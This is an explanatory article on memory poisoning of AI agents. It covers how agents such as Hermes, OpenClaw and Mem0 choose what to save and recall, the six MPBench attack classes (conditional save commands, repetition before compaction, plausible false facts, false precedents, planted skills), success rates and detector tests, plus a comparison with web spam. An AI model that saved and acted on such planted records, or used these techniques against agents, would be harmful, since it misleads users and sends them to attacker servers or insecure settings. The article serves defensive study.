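# Attacks on What AI Agents Choose to Remember

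## How does an AI agent decide what to save and what to recall?

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps, using tools such as a browser, email or files. Whatever the model reads stays in its context window, the text it can take in at once, only until the session ends. Developers have therefore given many agents a long-term memory, a store of records that the agent can retrieve in later sessions. A coding agent might save notes on how to build a project, and a personal assistant might save its user's time zone and diet.

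An agent reads far more text than it can usefully keep, and every saved word costs money each time the model rereads it. So some part of the system has to choose what to save and, later, which saved records to recall. Its selection rules are the criteria for those choices, whether a programmer wrote them as a formula or a model applies them by judgement.

Much of what agents read is written by strangers, and a stranger who understands an agent's rules for what to save and recall can write text to fit them. Security researchers call it memory poisoning when an attacker causes an agent to hold records that affect its later behaviour. A planted record is one whose content the attacker determined. Agents save and recall planted records through the same process as true and useful ones, so this section first explains how that process ordinarily works.

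### One fact, from a web page to a later session

Suppose a user asks an agent to draw a map. The agent reads in a mapping library's documentation that the library needs Python 3.11 or newer, so it installs the right version and draws the map. During the task, the memory writer (the model or module that decides what to save and how to word it) predicts that the requirement will matter again and saves a short note: "Mapping library needs Python 3.11+." When the session ends, the agent loses the text of the web page, but the note stays on disk.

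Three weeks later, the user asks the agent to set up the same project on a new laptop. The retriever, which selects saved records to add to the model's context, compares this request with the store and adds the note. The agent checks the Python version first.

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides this path into writing, retrieval and utilization. The fact can be lost at any stage. The writer may discard it or reword it beyond recognition, the retriever may rank it too low, and the model may receive it but not use it. The paper's hostile example follows the same path as the harmless one. A documentation page falsely names an attacker's server as the official mirror for some software, the agent saves that as an installation note, and in a later session it recommends the server. *A Survey on Long-Term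 Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) adds a storage phase between writing and retrieval, in which the system indexes, merges, compresses and evicts records. It also adds phases for sharing records between agents and for forgetting them.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines a memory system more formally, as a store S, a write function W and a retrieval function R. W takes the current context and produces an update to the store. R takes a query and returns a subset of the stored entries. The input to W matters because the context is a single run of text that includes the user's own words, web pages and tool output.

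An agent stores three types of memory. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, like the Python requirement. Experience memory holds past actions and their results, such as which installation command failed and which worked. Procedural memory holds sets of steps that the agent can load and follow when a matching task comes up. Dash and colleagues consider procedural memory the most consequential type to write to, because it directly governs what the agent does, while a fact only informs its reasoning.

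### Four ways to write a record

Dash and colleagues sort the ways of writing by what sets a write off and by who or what determines its content.

The simplest trigger for saving a memory is an explicit request. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that a user can tell Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to remember that the project's tests need a local database, and the agent saves that. The request both triggers the save and determines what is saved. It doesn't have to come from the user, since a model can mistake a command in a web page for a genuine request. A request also doesn't guarantee that anything is saved. Hermes Agent, made by the AI company Nous Research, saves something only when the model calls a memory tool, and Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* warns that small models often say they will remember something and then save nothing.

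Most agents also have a standing policy, set in the developer's instructions, to save whatever is relevant or important. Any content that arrives during a task can then trigger a write if the model decides it qualifies. Claude Code saves a note when the model thinks the information would be useful in a future conversation. Hermes's policy is to save preferences, facts about the machine, corrections, project conventions and completed work, and to leave out trivia, raw data and anything easy to look up again. A background review after a turn can save more. By default no human approves any of these writes, although Nous Research offers a setting that holds each one until the user approves it.

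Compaction is the third route. When a conversation outgrows the context window, or a session closes, the system replaces the long history with a summary, and some of that summary may go into long-term memory. A threshold in the software triggers this, but the content of the summary depends on the compaction prompt and on what the model treats as important. Before summarizing, OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps its memory as plain text files, runs a silent turn that reminds the model to save important context to a daily note. This step is reportedly on by default.

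Finally, an agent can turn a task it has just completed into a reusable procedure. It may do this after finding a new way through a problem, recovering from an error, being corrected by the user or simply succeeding, and the agent itself judges whether the work is worth keeping as a procedure. In a harmless example from the newsletter CodeCut's *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills*, Hermes debugged a script that cleaned data and trained a small classifier, then wrote a skill file called "data-cleaning-for-machine-learning" without being asked. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, Hermes at first sees only a list of skill names and short descriptions, and it opens a file when a task seems to need it.

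A language model makes the decision in all but the first of these routes, following instructions that use words like "relevant", "important" and "useful" without defining them. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with older systems that scored candidate memories by hand-made rules, and proposes admission control, a check that every candidate must pass before the system saves it.

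### How Mem0 and A-MEM rewrite what they save

Some developers leave the writing to a separate memory system. Mem0 is a widely cited one, and its first published design shows how much happens between reading a fact and storing it. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, fed each new pair of messages to a language model together with a running summary of the conversation and the ten messages before. The model extracted candidate facts. For each candidate the system then fetched the ten most similar records already in the store and showed them to the model, which chose one of four operations:

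- ADD, if the store held nothing equivalent;
- UPDATE, if the candidate supplemented an existing record;
- DELETE, if it contradicted one;
- NOOP, if nothing needed to change.

If a store contains the record "Mapping library runs on Python 3.9", the new requirement contradicts it, so the model would probably delete the old record. That is sensible if the documentation has changed. But the model decides by comparing what the two statements mean, and no step in the procedure compares their sources.

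A-MEM goes further in letting new records alter old ones. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A-MEM*, modelled it on the Zettelkasten, a card index of short linked notes. Each note keeps the original text and a timestamp, and a model adds keywords, tags and a description of the context. The system finds the existing notes most similar to the new one, and the model decides which to link. The model may then rewrite the keywords, tags and descriptions of those similar notes, replacing the earlier versions. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found that the released code does all this in two model calls per memory, one to build the note and one to link and rewrite. Because the system searches the whole note, a keyword added by the model can help a future query find the note even if the keyword appears nowhere in the original text.

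Mem0 has since stopped overwriting records. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company replaced the two-stage procedure with a single model call that only adds records, because updates had sometimes erased key information and deletions had removed things that mattered later. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the store now keeps both cities. The new version also saves the agent's own statements, such as a confirmation that it has booked a flight, and gives them the same weight as the user's. Mem0 tells developers that without overwriting or deletion the store keeps growing, so retrieval now has to separate relevant records from irrelevant ones.

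### Embedding similarity

Nearly every retriever starts from a measure of how close two texts are in meaning. A small neural network called the encoder turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as arrows in space. To compute it, the retriever multiplies the lists position by position, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths. A value of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

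Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. Three are enough to show the arithmetic. Say the encoder gives these lists (the numbers are invented):

- the query "Set up the map project on my new laptop": (3, 4, 0)
- the record "Mapping library needs Python 3.11+": (4, 3, 0)
- the record "User has accepted a job in Lisbon": (0, 3, 4)

Each arrow has length 5, since 3² + 4² = 25. For the library note, the products add up to 12 + 12 + 0 = 24, and 24 / 25 = 0.96. For the job, they add up to 0 + 12 + 0 = 12, and 12 / 25 = 0.48, so the library note is the closer match. A-MEM ranks every note this way and returns the top few, usually ten. It makes no model call at this stage, and the ranking doesn't depend on whether a note is true or who wrote it. Similarity measures what a text is about, so a false note about the mapping library can rank as high as a true one.

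### The Generative Agents score

Closeness in meaning was only one part of the scheme that shaped the field. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park and colleagues filled a simulated town with 25 characters, each run by a language model, and let every character log what it perceived. To pick which memories should inform a character's next action, they added three terms:

score = recency + importance + relevance

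Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the current situation. Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for each hour of game time since the system last retrieved the memory, so it halves in a little under six days. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that a language model assigns once, when the memory is created. The system prompts the model to rate how poignant the event is, giving brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up or a college acceptance as examples of a 10. The model gave tidying a room a 2 and asking someone out on a date an 8. The system rescales each of the three scores to run from 0 to 1 across all stored memories and adds them with equal weights. It then gives the model the highest-scoring memories that fit into the context.

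We can apply the score to the two records above, counting ordinary hours. We assume that the agent last retrieved the library note three weeks (504 hours) ago and the news of the job 10 hours ago, and that a model rated their importance 4 and 8, respectively. We also assume that other records in the store span the full range of each term, so that rescaling leaves recency and relevance unchanged and turns an importance rating r into (r − 1) / 9.

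| Record | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping library needs Python 3.11+ | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 1.37 |
| User has accepted a job in Lisbon | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 2.21 |

The job record ranks first by a wide margin, although it has little to do with setting up a laptop. Two of the three terms ignore the query, so a recent and dramatic record has an advantage whatever the subject. Recency is also measured from the last retrieval, so recalling a memory once makes it easier to recall again. If the agent had recalled the library note an hour earlier, that note would have scored 2.29 and ranked first.

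The same importance ratings also triggered a second mechanism, reflection. Whenever the ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the model generated three broad questions about the latest 100 records and saved its answers to memory as new records. These conclusions were then ranked for retrieval along with the observations behind them.

### What current systems do differently

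According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme, though that is truer of the general idea than of the exact formula. A-MEM ranks by similarity alone and follows links between notes. Mem0 runs three searches in parallel, for similar meaning, matching keywords, and the same people, places or things, and combines the results. It also keeps a version of the recency term, ranking recently accessed records higher and idle ones lower without deleting them. OpenClaw combines similarity with keyword matching when it searches its notes. Some research systems go beyond fixed terms and learn from experience how useful each record is.

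Hermes goes further and does without a search, putting its whole built-in memory into the model's instructions at the start of every session. The memory consists of two files, one with the agent's notes and one with a profile of the user, limited to 2,200 and 1,375 characters, or about 1,300 tokens (word fragments) in all. Anything in them reaches the model, whatever the user asks about. If a new note would exceed the limit, the memory tool returns an error, and the model has to choose which older entries to shorten or remove before it can save the new one.

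Claude Code and OpenClaw mix the two approaches. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, whichever comes first. The model itself then opens files on particular topics as needed, choosing them largely by file name and by the index in the main file. OpenClaw loads a curated file of lasting facts and leaves most daily notes to search. A background process called dreaming moves material from the notes into the curated file. To qualify, an item must come from the owner or the agent and pass thresholds for its score, how often searches have recalled it and how varied those searches were. Items that searches recall often can therefore become a permanent part of what the agent loads, which takes the feedback in the recency term of *Generative Agents* a step further.

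### How well the choices serve an honest user

Developers commonly test saving and recall with *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories. The questions require a system to pick out a detail, combine details from several sessions, reason about dates, recognize that a fact has changed, or admit that it was never given the answer. The standard histories run to about 115,000 tokens, and a longer version runs to about 1.5 million. The user in these chats tends to reveal things in passing. For example, someone who has bought a car asks for help with car insurance, and the memory writer has to notice the purchase.

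In August 2024, Wu and colleagues tried 97 of the questions on ChatGPT's memory feature, using much shorter histories. With GPT-4o, it answered 58% correctly, compared with 92% when the same model could read the entire history. ChatGPT tended to overwrite crucial facts as the chat went on, while Coze, another commercial assistant, often failed to record what the user had only implied. Systems have improved a great deal since. Mem0 reports an overall score of 94.4 for its April 2026 version, which changed both writing and retrieval, up from 67.8 for the previous version. On questions about the assistant's own earlier statements, which the old version often failed to save, the score rose from 46.4 to 98.2.

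These numbers measure how useful a system is when nobody is trying to deceive the user. Wu and colleagues assembled the histories so that the filler sessions would conflict as little as possible with the facts in question, so a system scores well by catching every passing remark and rarely needs to check whether one is true. Scores are lower with larger stores. On the BEAM benchmark, Mem0 scored 64.1 with histories of one million tokens and 48.6 with ten million. The company explains that at the larger size its system cannot always retrieve the right memory over other close matches. At one million tokens, its weakest category was resolving contradictions, at 35.7.

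## How does an attack on memory selection differ from prompt injection?

There are two ways an attacker could write the earlier documentation page, which falsely names their server as the official mirror for some software. In one version, they order the agent to install the software from their server. In the other, they give the server's address in the installation section, between the supported Python versions and the licence, in the same flat tone as the true facts around it and without addressing anyone.

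An order planted in a web page is a prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines as instructions placed in external content to make a model do something its user did not ask for. It fails if the model declines to take orders from web pages. A plain statement on the page that gives a false address for an official mirror is a selection attack, because it meets the agent's own standard of what is worth keeping. A memory writer that looks for facts likely to matter again should save the address of an official mirror, and saving it would be correct if the address were genuine.

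Prompt injection gets a model to follow an attacker's commands, while an attack on memory selection influences its judgement about what to remember. Developers can train a model to ignore commands from untrusted sources without making it much less useful, but they can't train it to ignore facts from those sources, because users send agents to the web to find facts.

The attacks also differ in timing. Dash and colleagues note that an ordinary injection must be in the context every time it takes effect, while memory poisoning needs only one successful write. After that, the agent reads the planted claim in its own notes and treats it as something it already knows.

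In practice the boundary is less clear. OpenAI reports that the most effective real injections now resemble social engineering more than blunt commands. In one email that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025, the attacker hid a request for employee data in a list of plausible office chores and added that the assistant was fully authorized to handle it. The attack worked in half the tests with one particular user prompt. Still, the email contains a request for action, unlike the false mirror. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes memory and context poisoning as a separate entry in the security organization's top-ten list of risks for agents. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps* reports that a Google DeepMind taxonomy also puts attacks on long-term memory in a separate class.

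### An outsider who can only publish

In Dash and colleagues' threat model, the attacker is an outsider who can put content where an agent might read it, such as a web page, a document, an email or the output of a tool. The attacker can't read or edit the agent's memory, change the developer's instructions, pose as the user or see the model's reasoning, and doesn't know which model the agent runs or what it already remembers. To succeed, the attacker has to get the agent to save a record to memory, control what the record contains, and have the agent recall it in a later session and act on it.

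An outsider needs little knowledge to exploit any of the routes into an agent's memory. For a standing save policy, the outsider needs content that looks like what such a policy would keep, but not the policy's exact wording. For compaction, it helps to know roughly how much text the agent can hold. For skills, it is enough to know that the agent writes them. Much of this information is public. For example, Nous Research publishes sample entries for Hermes, including a project's test command and a server's port number, and sensibly recommends compact entries that combine several related facts.

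Some studies give the attacker a stronger position. In *MemPoison* (2026), which studies attacks built to survive the memory writer's rewording, the attacker chats with the agent directly. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) puts the malicious content into user messages or other conversation in 43.5% of its 310 cases. A high success rate in such a setting is evidence about how memory handles malicious content once it arrives through a privileged channel, but it doesn't measure how often a stranger's web page would succeed.

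### Text that says "remember this"

The case is borderline if the documentation page tells the agent to remember the false mirror for future installations. The attack uses prompt injection, because the agent has to obey an untrusted instruction to create the record, but it results in memory poisoning. The retriever will treat that record like any other, and a later session will contain the false address without the instruction that put it there.

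*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied this hybrid, in which an outsider controls only a document and wraps the false memory in "an instruction pattern" that induces the system to save it. When GPT-5.5 managed its own memory, it saved false memories about the user's preferences and beliefs in 4.2% of attempts with a simple version of the attack, a fabricated user review, and in 99.8% with wording found by an automated search. A model's resistance to crude commands is therefore weak evidence that it will resist better ones. Companies have used the same technique commercially, in website links containing instructions for an assistant to remember the company.

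Commands and facts can be hard to tell apart, even in an ordinary sentence. Dash and colleagues list "the user requires" among the phrases typical of an explicit command to save. Yet one of their examples of a fact without a command is an email stating that the user requires the agent to skip all authentication steps. That statement gives no order, but a model could mistake it for one. The model could also save it simply because user preferences are worth saving.

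### Nine weaknesses in the path to memory

Dash and colleagues identify nine weaknesses that an outsider can exploit. Two are common to language models in general. Nothing in the structure of a model's context separates instructions from data, and the model can't reliably tell which source a statement came from when the context combines text from several sources. Two more are in the developers' prompts. Save policies are vague, and compaction prompts rarely ask the model to treat trusted and untrusted material differently.

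The other five lie in the software around the model:

- No step checks a memory between the decision to save it and the store.
- All sources share one context, so a web page can affect what the model decides to save about the user.
- An outsider can lengthen a document until it sets off compaction while the planted claim is still in view.
- Agents that write their own skills save them without inspection.
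- When such an agent revises a skill, it treats every step that ran without an error as proven, so a malicious step that runs smoothly becomes more entrenched with use.

Only one of the nine weaknesses, the lack of a marker separating instructions from data, concerns whether the model obeys commands. The other eight would remain even if the agent's model never followed an outsider's commands.

The list describes typical systems, and individual products differ. For example, Nous Research's current documentation describes a scan that blocks memory entries containing invisible characters or matching known patterns of prompt injection and credential theft. But a plain sentence naming the wrong mirror may contain none of these signs, so the scan could miss it.

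### Six ways to plant a record

Dash and colleagues used this analysis to build MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases in six classes. Two of the classes use commands. In explicit command insertion, the content tells the agent to save something. In conditional command insertion, it tells the agent to save something if the user says "yes" or "ok", which the user is likely to say anyway. In one example, the agent summarizes a document and asks the user a question. When the user answers "yes", the agent records that the user is exempt from two-factor authentication for 90 days, which the user did not approve.

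The third class, salience-driven compaction poisoning, depends on repetition. A model that summarizes a long session has to drop most of it, and a point made three times looks more central than a point made once. This is a fair clue in honest writing, since people tend to repeat what matters. The attacker therefore puts at least three versions of one claim, such as that returning users don't need two-factor authentication, in separate sections. The wording varies, so no single sentence looks odd, and the summary records the claim as a main point even though one author wrote every mention.

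Policy-conformant fact injection is the purest selection attack. In one example, a network guide mentions that users of the office Wi-Fi routinely re-enter their credentials at an address that belongs to the attacker. The guide contains no instruction to save this, but it looks like a durable fact about the user's working environment. Under many save policies, the agent should keep such facts, so it records this one as network policy. The false fact can also be about the user, as in the email about authentication.

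False precedent insertion exploits the agent's experience memory, where a record typically contains a task, an approach and an outcome. The attacker writes a file in that form, describing how somebody successfully set up a data pipeline using a configuration fetched from an address the attacker controls. Because the agent chooses which experiences to remember by whether they succeeded, it may store this account as a procedure that worked, even though it never did the task itself. It may then fetch the same configuration the next time a user asks for a pipeline.

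In skill-procedure insertion, the agent turns a similar account into a skill file that includes the malicious fetch as a step. This is more serious because skills govern the agent's actions directly. Dash and colleagues use almost the same text to illustrate this class and the false precedent, which differ in what the agent turns the text into.

### From a saved record to a successful attack

Dash and colleagues tested these attacks on OpenClaw and Hermes, using default settings and the same model for both, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. In each test, the agent received an ordinary task, such as reading a file or handling an email, and the task material contained the planted content. A separate language model then inspected the memory store and judged whether any entry conveyed the attacker's meaning, even if reworded. If one did, a new session opened with a related question, and a judge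 decided whether the agent's response reflected the planted record.

The names of the two resulting figures can be misleading. Dash and colleagues call the first the attack success rate (ASR), but it measures only how often a record is saved. The second, which they call retrieval success, covers only cases where the record was saved. It is also stricter than its name suggests, because a record that the agent recalls but ignores counts as a failure.

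End-to-end success is the share of all attempts in which the agent saves the record and later acts on it. It equals write success multiplied by conditional retrieval success. For policy-fitting facts on Hermes, these rates were 64.50% and 42.12%, so out of 1,000 attempts, Hermes would save about 645 records and act on about 272 of them, or 27% of all attempts. On OpenClaw, the rates were 8.33% and 5.93%, so the agent would save and act on about 5 records in 1,000 attempts, or 0.5%.

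| Attack class | OpenClaw: saved | Acted on, if saved | End to end | Hermes: saved | Acted on, if saved | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
| Policy-fitting fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
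| False precedent | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
| Skill procedure | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% |

In the end-to-end columns, the attacks that agents saved more often did not always succeed more often. OpenClaw saved conditional commands almost four times as often as explicit ones, but the two kinds of attack succeeded about equally often. On Hermes, false precedents were easier to plant than explicit commands but less likely to change what the agent did. The lowest OpenClaw figure, for policy-fitting facts, is also uncertain because it rests on few records. If all 600 cases ran on that agent, it saved about 50 records and acted on about 3.

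Other studies divide the attack into different stages, so their rates aren't directly comparable. Pulipaka and colleagues report recall and use separately. When a later question was related to a planted memory about the user's preferences or beliefs, their retriever recalled the memory 90–95% of the time, depending on the model, and the assistant then acted on it 42–85% of the time. For unrelated questions, recall fell to 3–8%. MPBench includes only related questions, so its conditional figures don't measure how often a planted record would surface in a typical day's work.

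Chen and colleagues use "end-to-end attack success" only for attacks that complete the whole chain, from the write to memory through to the specified harm. They call a write alone "an intermediate outcome". Across 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model, the planted content stayed in memory in 84.2% of all cases. The agent recalled it in 76.1%, let it influence a decision in 53.7% and caused the specified harm in 50.3%. Most of the drop from 84.2% to 50.3% came after the agent had recalled the content, when it had to decide whether to rely on it.

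### Why Hermes was easier to poison than OpenClaw

Average write success in MPBench was 66.67% on Hermes and 34.25% on OpenClaw. OpenClaw's average excludes the attack class that relies on automatic skill creation, which OpenClaw did not support. On the five shared classes, the gap is slightly wider, at 68.33% against 34.25%. The gap is widest for policy-fitting facts, where the attack depends entirely on what the agent chooses to save without being asked.

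Dash and colleagues attribute this to Hermes's more permissive save policy, which fits the pattern. They also cite a compaction threshold of 2,200 characters, but that explanation is doubtful. Nous Research's current documentation gives this number as the size limit of the notes file, and reaching it doesn't trigger a summary.

Hermes loads its whole built-in memory into every session, so its conditional figures mostly measure whether the model acts on a record already in its context. According to Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw retrieved memories only when the model called a search tool, so a planted record could also fail because it was never retrieved. Today, OpenClaw's curated memory file loads without a search. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* also describes a rule that keeps memory files out of the automatic context if their recorded origin is untrusted.

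Dash and colleagues conclude that agents which write and retrieve more freely are proportionally easier to poison. They tested only two agents on one model, which is weak evidence for a proportional relationship, and the gap between the agents doesn't appear in every study. Chen and colleagues ran the same two agents, with their built-in memories, on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.5. Averaged over those models, write success was 83% on OpenClaw and 78% on Hermes, and end-to-end success was 52% and 53%.

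The choice of model may explain some of this, but the tasks may explain more. In a case that Chen and colleagues print in full, the user asks the agent to commit part of a document to long-term memory. A cautious policy on unrequested saving hardly applies when the user has requested the save. Together, the results suggest that a strict policy helps against content that the agent would save on its own initiative, but helps much less when the user has unknowingly vouched for the content.

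MPBench also simplifies how attacks arrive. For email, Slack and web browsing, the agent receives the planted text in a labelled block beside the user's question instead of fetching it. An instruction tells the agent to treat the block as untrusted external data. This warning could make the agent more careful than in real use, but the placement could also make the text harder to overlook. A language model wrote the cases from templates. Every case assumes that the agent reads the attacker's content, so the 27% for policy-fitting facts on Hermes is a rate per exposure. It excludes attacks that fail because no agent visits the attacker's page.

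### Injection detectors and plausible facts

If selection attacks were a form of prompt injection, existing prompt injection detectors should catch them. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors, ranging in size from PIGuard, a classifier with 86 million parameters, to PromptArmor, which uses a general language model with 70 billion. They measured how many attacks each detector caught and how many harmless inputs it wrongly flagged (the false positive rate), and split the attacks by whether the text carried visible markers.

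| Detector, as released | All attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged | Caught with visible markers | Caught without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |

DataFilter flagged harmless text more often than attacks, which makes it useless for this purpose. PromptArmor was clearly the best, but it caught attacks without visible markers at only half the rate of attacks with them. When attacks are rare, most of the documents it flags will be harmless, even though its false positive rate is low. If an agent read 10,000 documents, 10 of which contained a planted fact without markers, PromptArmor would catch about 4 of the 10 and flag about 100 harmless documents.

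Dash and colleagues group repetition attacks with those that have visible markers, although their example of a repetition attack consists of three plain statements, not commands. The 84.44% detection rate therefore also covers attacks that aren't injections, and the split between attacks with and without visible markers is only a rough proxy for the difference between obedience and judgement.

The researchers then retrained PIGuard and CommandSans on memory poisoning and adapted PromptArmor to it. CommandSans's false positive rate fell from 45.00% to 8.67% and its detection rate rose from 52.33% to 61.00%, so the researchers' conclusion that there was no meaningful improvement is too harsh on it. PromptArmor got slightly worse. On attacks without markers, though, all three ended up between 42% and 47%, despite their very different sizes and methods.

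That similarity supports the view of Dash and colleagues that the input limits detection, not the detectors. OpenAI makes the same point about polished injections, where detecting an attack becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. To recognize the false installation page, a detector would need to know which server is the real mirror, which it can't learn from the page. Detection may even have been easier in this test because many of MPBench's planted facts concern skipped security checks or requests for credentials, which look suspicious in themselves. A false fact about a more ordinary subject would contain fewer signs of an attack.

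## How were search engines and recommender systems manipulated, and what limited it?

People were exploiting the selection rules of search engines and recommender systems long before AI agents had memories. A search engine decides which pages to show for a query, and a recommender system decides which films, books or products to suggest. Both depend on material that almost anyone can supply, and a place near the top of the list is worth money. As with the injection detectors in the last section, the difficulty was that a page's text often doesn't show whether the page deserves trust. The more successful defences used evidence from outside the text, such as who links to a page or how accurate a person's earlier ratings were.

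### From keyword stuffing to link farms

The author of a web page controls every word on it, so a search engine that ranks pages by their words is easy to mislead. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) describes how a pornography site might add thousands of keywords to its home page in a colour that makes them invisible to visitors. The search engine indexes the words anyway and returns the page to people searching for other subjects. This is usually called keyword stuffing.

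Links from other sites are harder to fake than words, because somebody else normally has to make them. PageRank, the link-based algorithm associated with Google's early success, gives each page p a score r(p):

r(p) = α × [sum of r(q) / ω(q) over all pages q that link to p] + (1 − α) / N

Here ω(q) is the number of links on page q, N is the number of pages on the web, and α is usually 0.85. A link is worth more if it comes from a page with a high score and few other links. The last term, which we call b, is a small base score that every page receives even if nobody links to it.

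A link farm works because every page gets a base score, b, even if nobody links to it. Suppose an attacker has a page with no incoming links and creates 100 new pages that each link only to it. Each new page scores b and passes on 0.85b, so the attacker's page now scores b + 100 × 0.85b = 86b. If that page also links back to all 100, some of the score circulates and its score rises to about 310b. An honest page with ten outgoing links would need a score of 1,000b to contribute as much through one link as the 100 empty pages do together. PageRank had made manipulation harder, but only by requiring attackers to create extra pages.

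### TrustRank and its vetted seeds

Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed to take the free base score away from pages that nobody had checked. In their algorithm, TrustRank, a person inspects a small set of pages, the seeds, and only the good ones receive a base score. All other pages have to obtain trust through links:

t(p) = α × [sum of t(q) / ω(q) over all pages q that link to p] + (1 − α) × d(p)

The value d(p) is an equal share for each good seed and 0 for every other page. The factor α reduces trust at every step, since a page many links away from a seed is less certain to be good. Dividing by ω(q) splits a page's trust among its links, since people who link to hundreds of pages tend to choose them with less care.

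The link farm now gains nothing. Its 100 pages have no base score and no links from trusted pages, so each scores 0 and passes on 0, and adding a million more would not change that.

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested this on about 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. They looked for seeds whose links led, directly or through other sites, to as much of the web as possible. Spam was common among the best candidates because some spammers had copied an entire web directory with all its outgoing links. The researchers therefore kept only the roughly 7,900 of the top 25,000 candidates that appeared in a major directory, examined the first 1,250 by hand and accepted 178. An identifiable organization, such as a university, government body or company, controlled the content of each accepted site.

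To check the results, one researcher inspected a separate sample of 1,000 sites. Of the 748 usable sites, 135 were spam. The researchers divided each algorithm's ranking into 20 groups, with few sites in the top groups and millions in the bottom ones. Almost 20% of the sampled sites in PageRank's second-highest group were spam, while TrustRank's top five groups contained virtually none. TrustRank moved the spam sites in PageRank's second group down seven groups on average.

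TrustRank was much less useful lower in its ranking. A search engine that kept only the top ten groups would have retained 55% of the good sites in the sample and, by the paper's precision figure, about 41% of the spam. More than 13 million sites, over a third of the total, had no incoming links. TrustRank gave them all a score of zero, so it could not distinguish a useful new site from an abandoned or malicious one.

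The method also assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones. In the paper's example of seven pages, four good and three bad, one good page links to a spam page by mistake. This gives the spam page a score of 0.13, slightly more than the 0.12 of another good page. A third good page has no incoming links and scores 0. On the real web, a spammer can get such a link by posting on an unmoderated message board. A spammer can also publish something useful, such as a copy of Unix documentation, and wait for good sites to link to it. Hidden links on the useful pages then pass trust to the spam.

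### Borrowed reputation

Google's spam policies still prohibit keyword stuffing, hidden text and links bought to raise a page's rank, so these old methods evidently persist. Other rules cover attackers who acquire a reputation somebody else built. In March 2024, Google (2024) announced policies against three practices it had seen grow in popularity: expired domain abuse, scaled content abuse and site reputation abuse.

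Expired domain abuse means buying a lapsed web address for the search ranking it has built up. One of Google's examples is casino content on the former site of an elementary school. In site reputation abuse, an outsider publishes on a site that is still active, as when an educational site hosts a third party's sponsored reviews of payday loans. This works because Google generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the rest of its site. The presumption gives honest authors' new pages a head start, but outsiders also pay for that advantage. Scaled content abuse exploits how easy text is to produce. One example is using generative AI to write large numbers of pages that offer readers little.

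Google enforces these rules with automated systems and human reviewers. A reviewer who suspects site reputation abuse checks whether the page has a named author, whether its design and quality match the rest of the site, whether copies appear elsewhere, and how much editorial control the host exercises. No single factor is decisive. Google may then demote or remove the page, and the site's owner can appeal.

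Google uses a milder remedy in search results shown to users in the European Economic Area. It may treat the outsider's pages as separate from the main site and rank them on their own merits, without a manual penalty. The pages gradually lose the reputation they borrowed from the main site, but this doesn't establish whether they are any good.

*Topical TrustRank*, a 2006 follow-up to TrustRank, observed that no single method could detect every kind of search spam. Google's policies now list well over a dozen kinds, and the company reserves the right to act against others. Search engines have kept spam under control through continual work by people who can see the whole index, and no ranking formula has made that work unnecessary.

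### Fake profiles in recommender systems

Many recommender systems use collaborative filtering, which predicts what someone will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes. An attacker can create accounts that appear to share those tastes and use them to rate a product highly. *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, 2005) gives an example in which an author called Eve wants a bookshop's system to recommend her book to a customer called Alice. The table shows some of the example's figures, with ratings from 0 to 1. Similarity is the correlation between a person's ratings and Alice's, and 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly.

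| Profile | Book A | Book B | Book C | Book D | Similarity to Alice | Eve's book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | ? |
| Real user 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.0 |
| Real user 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.87 | 0.2 |
| Real user 3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | – | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| Fake user 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
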